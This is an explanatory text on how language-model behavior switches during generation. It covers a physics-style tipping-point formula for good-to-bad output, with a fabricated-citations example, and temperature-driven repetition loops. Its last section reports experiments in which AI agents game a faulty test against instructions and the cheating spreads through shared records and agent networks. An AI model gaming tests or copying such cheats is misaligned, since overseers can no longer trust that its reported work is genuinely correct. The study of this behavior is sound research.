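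## Switches during use, with the weights fixed

Once training ends, a language model's weights stay fixed, but its behavior can still change suddenly in the middle of a reply. Each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next one, so generation is a dynamical system too. Its state is the text so far, and its update rule is the step that picks the next token.

### A formula for the switch

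In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), the physicists Johnson and Huo derived a formula for when a reply turns from good to bad. Their model has a single attention head and represents each type of content as a vector, a list of numbers. In the notation of their later papers, B is good content, D is bad content, and A and C are other content from the prompt. The dot product of two vectors, such as $A \cdot B$, is large if both are long and point in similar directions.

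The head computes a weighted average of all the vectors in the text so far:

$$N = \frac{\sum_i e^{Q \cdot S_i}\, S_i}{\sum_i e^{Q \cdot S_i}}$$

Here $S_i$ is the vector of token $i$ and $Q$ is the vector of the latest token. The next token is the type of content whose vector has the highest dot product with $N$.

As the model produces more B's, $N$ moves toward B. This would seem to make B safer, but if $D \cdot B$ is larger than $B \cdot B$, a text made only of B's favors D. (This requires D to be the longer vector, because no vector of B's length has a higher dot product with B than B itself.) The prompt gives B a lead at first, and each new B uses up some of it. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, give the number of B's before the switch as

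$$n^* = \frac{\sum_P (P \cdot B - P \cdot D)\, e^{P \cdot B}}{(B \cdot D - B \cdot B)\, e^{B \cdot B}}$$

rounded up to a whole number, where $P$ runs over the tokens before the first B.

A worked example comes from Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*. It imitates a real case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. A stands for the facts of the case, B for sound legal argument, C for an unsettled legal question and D for invented citations:

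$$A = (0.4, -0.3), \quad B = (0.8, 0), \quad C = (-0.2, -0.2), \quad D = (0.9, 0.5)$$

The prompt is ACCA. The model first adds two more A's and then starts to produce B's, so four A's and two C's come before the first B. Each token changes B's lead over D as follows:

| Token | Calculation | Change in B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(0.32 - 0.21)\,e^{0.32}$ | $+0.151$ |
| C | $(-0.16 + 0.28)\,e^{-0.16}$ | $+0.102$ |
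| B | $(0.64 - 0.72)\,e^{0.64}$ | $-0.152$ |

B therefore starts with a lead of about 0.81, which lasts for 0.81/0.152 = 5.3 tokens, so the switch comes after six B's. Calculating the scores directly gives the same result, with B still ahead of D after five B's (0.453 to 0.450) and D ahead after six (0.477 to 0.472). From then on the output is all D, because D's dot product with itself is higher still.

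Restrepo and colleagues chose these vectors for illustration, so the example doesn't show that ChatGPT invented the opinions in this way. It also contradicts their claim that the unsettled question C is the main destabilizing element, because in their numbers each C adds to B's lead. With the prompt AA instead of ACCA, the switch comes after only two B's.

### Is a change of leader a bifurcation?

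*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) accurately describes the switch itself as a "first passage", the first time that a moving quantity reaches a boundary. The switch is not a bifurcation, because the vectors stay the same throughout the reply and the number of tokens is the system's time. $N$ drifts smoothly toward B until it crosses the line on which B and D have equal scores.

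The same equations do contain a bifurcation, which appears if we vary the vectors. As the first entry of D falls from 0.9 to 0.85 and then to 0.81, the number of B's before the switch rises from 6 to 12 and then to 65. At 0.8 and below, the switch never happens. A text of B's and a text of D's can then each continue forever, so there are two stable long-run states. When the entry rises past 0.8 again, the good state, the text of B's, is lost. Lowering the entry again would not restore it while the text is still full of D's, which is hysteresis.

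A user can't adjust this parameter, however, because training sets the vectors. Johnson and Huo note that alignment training could in principle separate B and D far enough to make the good state permanent. Nobody has gradually moved such a vector in a real model to look for the threshold.

Random sampling also makes the switch more gradual. Chatbots usually pick each token with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/T}$, where $T$ is the sampling temperature, instead of always picking the highest-scoring one. In the example, at $T = 0.1$, the probability of D rather than B would rise only from 49% after five B's to 51% after six. Scores in real models are often much further apart, so their switches could be sharper.

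### What the formula predicted in real models

A real transformer has many layers, usually with several heads each. To apply the formula, Johnson and Huo replace all of them with one effective head, assume the model always picks the most likely token, and treat each sentence as a single vector, the average of its token vectors.

In February 2026, Johnson and Huo tested this version on six models with 124 to 410 million weights (*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*). They built the vectors for good and bad content by averaging each model's internal activity over six phrases of each kind. On the shape of the Earth, for example, "round" was good and "flat" was bad. For 18 combinations of model and prompt, they predicted whether bad content would come immediately or only after some good content. They excluded two combinations that were too close to the boundary. Their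 predictions were correct for 15 of the other 16.

The reported p-value of 0.0003 comes from comparing this result with coin flipping, which is too easy a standard because bad content usually came immediately. The formula was right in 16 of the 18 cases, but always predicting "immediately" would have been right in 13. A rule that is right 13 times in 18 on average would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time.

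In July, Huo and Johnson reported success in 19 of 21 cases across seven models with 124 million to 12 billion weights. Six were the models from February. The seventh, Pythia-12B, contributed only three cases, so there is little evidence about larger models. Huo and Johnson acknowledge that most cases fall into one class and that the cases are not independent.

The advance prediction was therefore modest. The calculation used the prompt and the first token of the reply, and the success rates measure only whether bad content came immediately or later, not the value of $n^*$. The outcome was also defined by the model's internal activity, as the first token at which the same comparison of dot products favors D. Because the prediction and the outcome use the same measure, some of their agreement probably follows from that definition.

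As a more independent check, the February study had an AI model and human readers judge 704 generated sentences. In 16 of 18 cases, their judgments matched the internal measure on whether bad content appeared. Both mismatches involved negation, since the vector for "The Earth is not flat" resembles the one for "The Earth is flat." But the judges also counted off-topic and degenerate sentences as bad, and small, old models such as GPT-2 readily produce those.

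No one has used the formula to predict a switch in a commercial chatbot. Johnson and Huo cite a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which ChatGPT-4o gave harmful content in 53% of 1,200 responses, and they argue that the pattern fits their theory. They could not calculate $n^*$ because the model's internal vectors are not public. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) goes further, presenting the theory as a way to forecast shifts in deployed AI. It uses the sign of $C \cdot (D - B)$ as the order parameter, where $C$ now stands for the whole conversation so far. That choice is reasonable because the sign separates good output from bad, but a forecast also needs a rule for how $C$ will move.

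Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, used GPT-2's attention weights to predict which token should dominate in a given context. Suppressing the heads that best matched the theory changed the output probabilities as expected. This gives some outside support to the underlying picture of attention, in which dot products in attention heads help determine the winning token, but it doesn't test when a switch happens.

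The July theory adds layers, each with one simplified head. Every layer mixes some of the prompt back in, so adding layers delays the switch. In one version of the theory the delay levels off after about five layers, and in another it grows without limit. So $n^*$ for a single head could be far off for a deep model, even if the direction of the prediction is right.

If a model always picks the most likely token, anyone can find the switch by letting the model finish its reply, so the formula is useful only if it gives an earlier warning or shows how to prevent the switch. It may do both, since a monitor needs only a few extra dot products per token, and the numerator shows which additions to the prompt would extend B's lead.

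### Repetition loops and temperature

Repetition loops are closer to the engineering cases, because the sampling temperature is a smooth control parameter that a developer can set and hold. At low temperatures, a language model may repeat the same phrase until it reaches its length limit. Farid had GPT-2 and Pythia-160M continue 40 prompts, always choosing the most likely token. For each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, with a median length of 22 or 23 tokens.

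A text leaves the loop when the sampler happens to pick a different token. If the best alternative's score (its logit) is $\Delta$ below the repeated token's, the odds of picking it over the repeated token are $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is the sampling temperature. For a gap of 2, the odds are 0.14 at $T = 1$, 0.018 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.0013 at $T = 0.3$. The formula has the same form as the Arrhenius law for noise-driven escape, with the logit gap as the barrier, and here it follows directly from the sampling rule.

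One run without randomness is therefore enough to calculate the chance of escape at any temperature. Farid made 24 comparisons per model between such calculations and random sampling, and the probabilities never differed by more than 0.07. This is a quantitative prediction, but it requires a loop that has already formed.

The gap grows as the loop continues, because each repetition makes another one more likely. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap in the loop was 0.36 in the second repetition, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. Whether there is a critical temperature depends on how this growth continues. Suppose the gap grew by $\gamma \ln c$, where $c$ is the number of repetitions. The chance of escape during repetition $c$ would then be proportional to $c^{-\gamma/T}$. If $T$ is below $\gamma$, these chances have a finite sum, so a text could stay in its loop forever. Otherwise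 the sum is infinite, and every text would eventually escape.

In most loops, however, the gap leveled off, at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2. A text then escapes eventually at any temperature, and what matters is how long it runs. If each repetition offers $m$ ways out, half of the texts are still in the loop after $N$ repetitions at

$$T = \frac{\Delta}{\ln(mN/\ln 2)}$$

A longer text has more chances to escape, so it needs a lower temperature to keep repeating. For GPT-2, the median temperature fell from 0.67 for one repetition to 0.40 for 1,024. The formula is only approximate. With a gap of 4.2 and the three ways out that Farid fitted for GPT-2, it gives 0.50 for 1,024 repetitions instead of 0.40.

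Larger models had deeper loops. The median gap at which the Pythia models leveled off rose from 3.0 at 70 million weights to 4.8 at 1 billion. The share of texts that end in a loop also changes gradually with temperature. Among GPT-2 texts of 200 tokens, it was 68% at $T = 0.3$, 27% at 0.5 and at most 6% at 0.7.

A common sampling method does create a sharp threshold. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to $p$, and discards the rest. If the repeated token alone reaches $p$ at every step of the loop, no alternative remains and the loop is permanent. With a single rival, this happens when

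$$T \le \frac{\Delta}{\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)}$$

For $\Delta = 2$ and $p = 0.9$ the threshold is 0.91. Below it the loop is a permanent long-run state, and above it the text eventually leaves the loop, so this is a bifurcation in the strict sense, with a computable threshold. Additional rivals lower the threshold. Farid's loop experiments used plain sampling, so the threshold has been calculated but not yet measured.

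An established loop may survive at a temperature that would have prevented it from forming, because the gap grows while the text repeats. Farid raised the temperature whenever GPT-2 entered a loop. At a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of texts that ended in an exact loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. The repeated phrases remain in the text and keep influencing what follows.

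Reasoning models can get stuck without repeating themselves exactly. On 18 mathematics problems, Qwen3-0.6B reached the answer 61% of the time at $T = 0.6$ but 28% at $T = 0.2$. At the lower temperature it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens. The calculation for exact loops doesn't cover this kind of reworded repetition.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

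Text written by other models can also change a model's behavior. Vaid ran 17 experiments for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Writing code to pass the faulty test anyway counted as cheating. The weights never changed, so this cheating differs from cheating that a model learns in training.

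Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. But when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. The record of a rejected cheat still contains working code that passes the faulty test.

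The habit also carried over to new tasks. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Removing the earlier conversation largely removed the effect, so the conversation seems to sustain the behavior, as the repeated text does in a loop.

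To look for a threshold, one can ask how cheating depends on the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Accepted cheats | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The 44% is probably so high because these agents knew that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In another experiment, telling single agents this was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat. The first cheat has by far the largest effect, and further ones add little. If agents needed a critical number of examples, the first would make little difference. Models also vary widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

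A threshold could still exist at the level of a group. A disease spreads widely only if each case causes more than one new case on average, and cheating might spread the same way. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, 64 planted honest agents and no labels on anyone's work. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The cheating rate was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbor and 2% among the others.

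This is good evidence of contagion, but not of a threshold. Some of the cheating also had other origins. The planted cheater had only six neighbors among 191 ordinary agents, or about 3%, so most of the initial 11% can't have copied it directly. Some may have reacted to the failures of honest agents. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none of those who saw an empty record did. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

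The share of honest agents who post warnings would be a suitable control parameter. Vaid tested only the two extremes. After three rounds, cheating was 30% when all honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they all posted warnings. Testing intermediate shares in networks of several sizes would show whether the spread of cheating falls gradually or collapses at a critical share. Starting some networks with one cheater and others with many would show whether cheating persists once it is common, even when enough agents post warnings to stop it from spreading from a single cheater.
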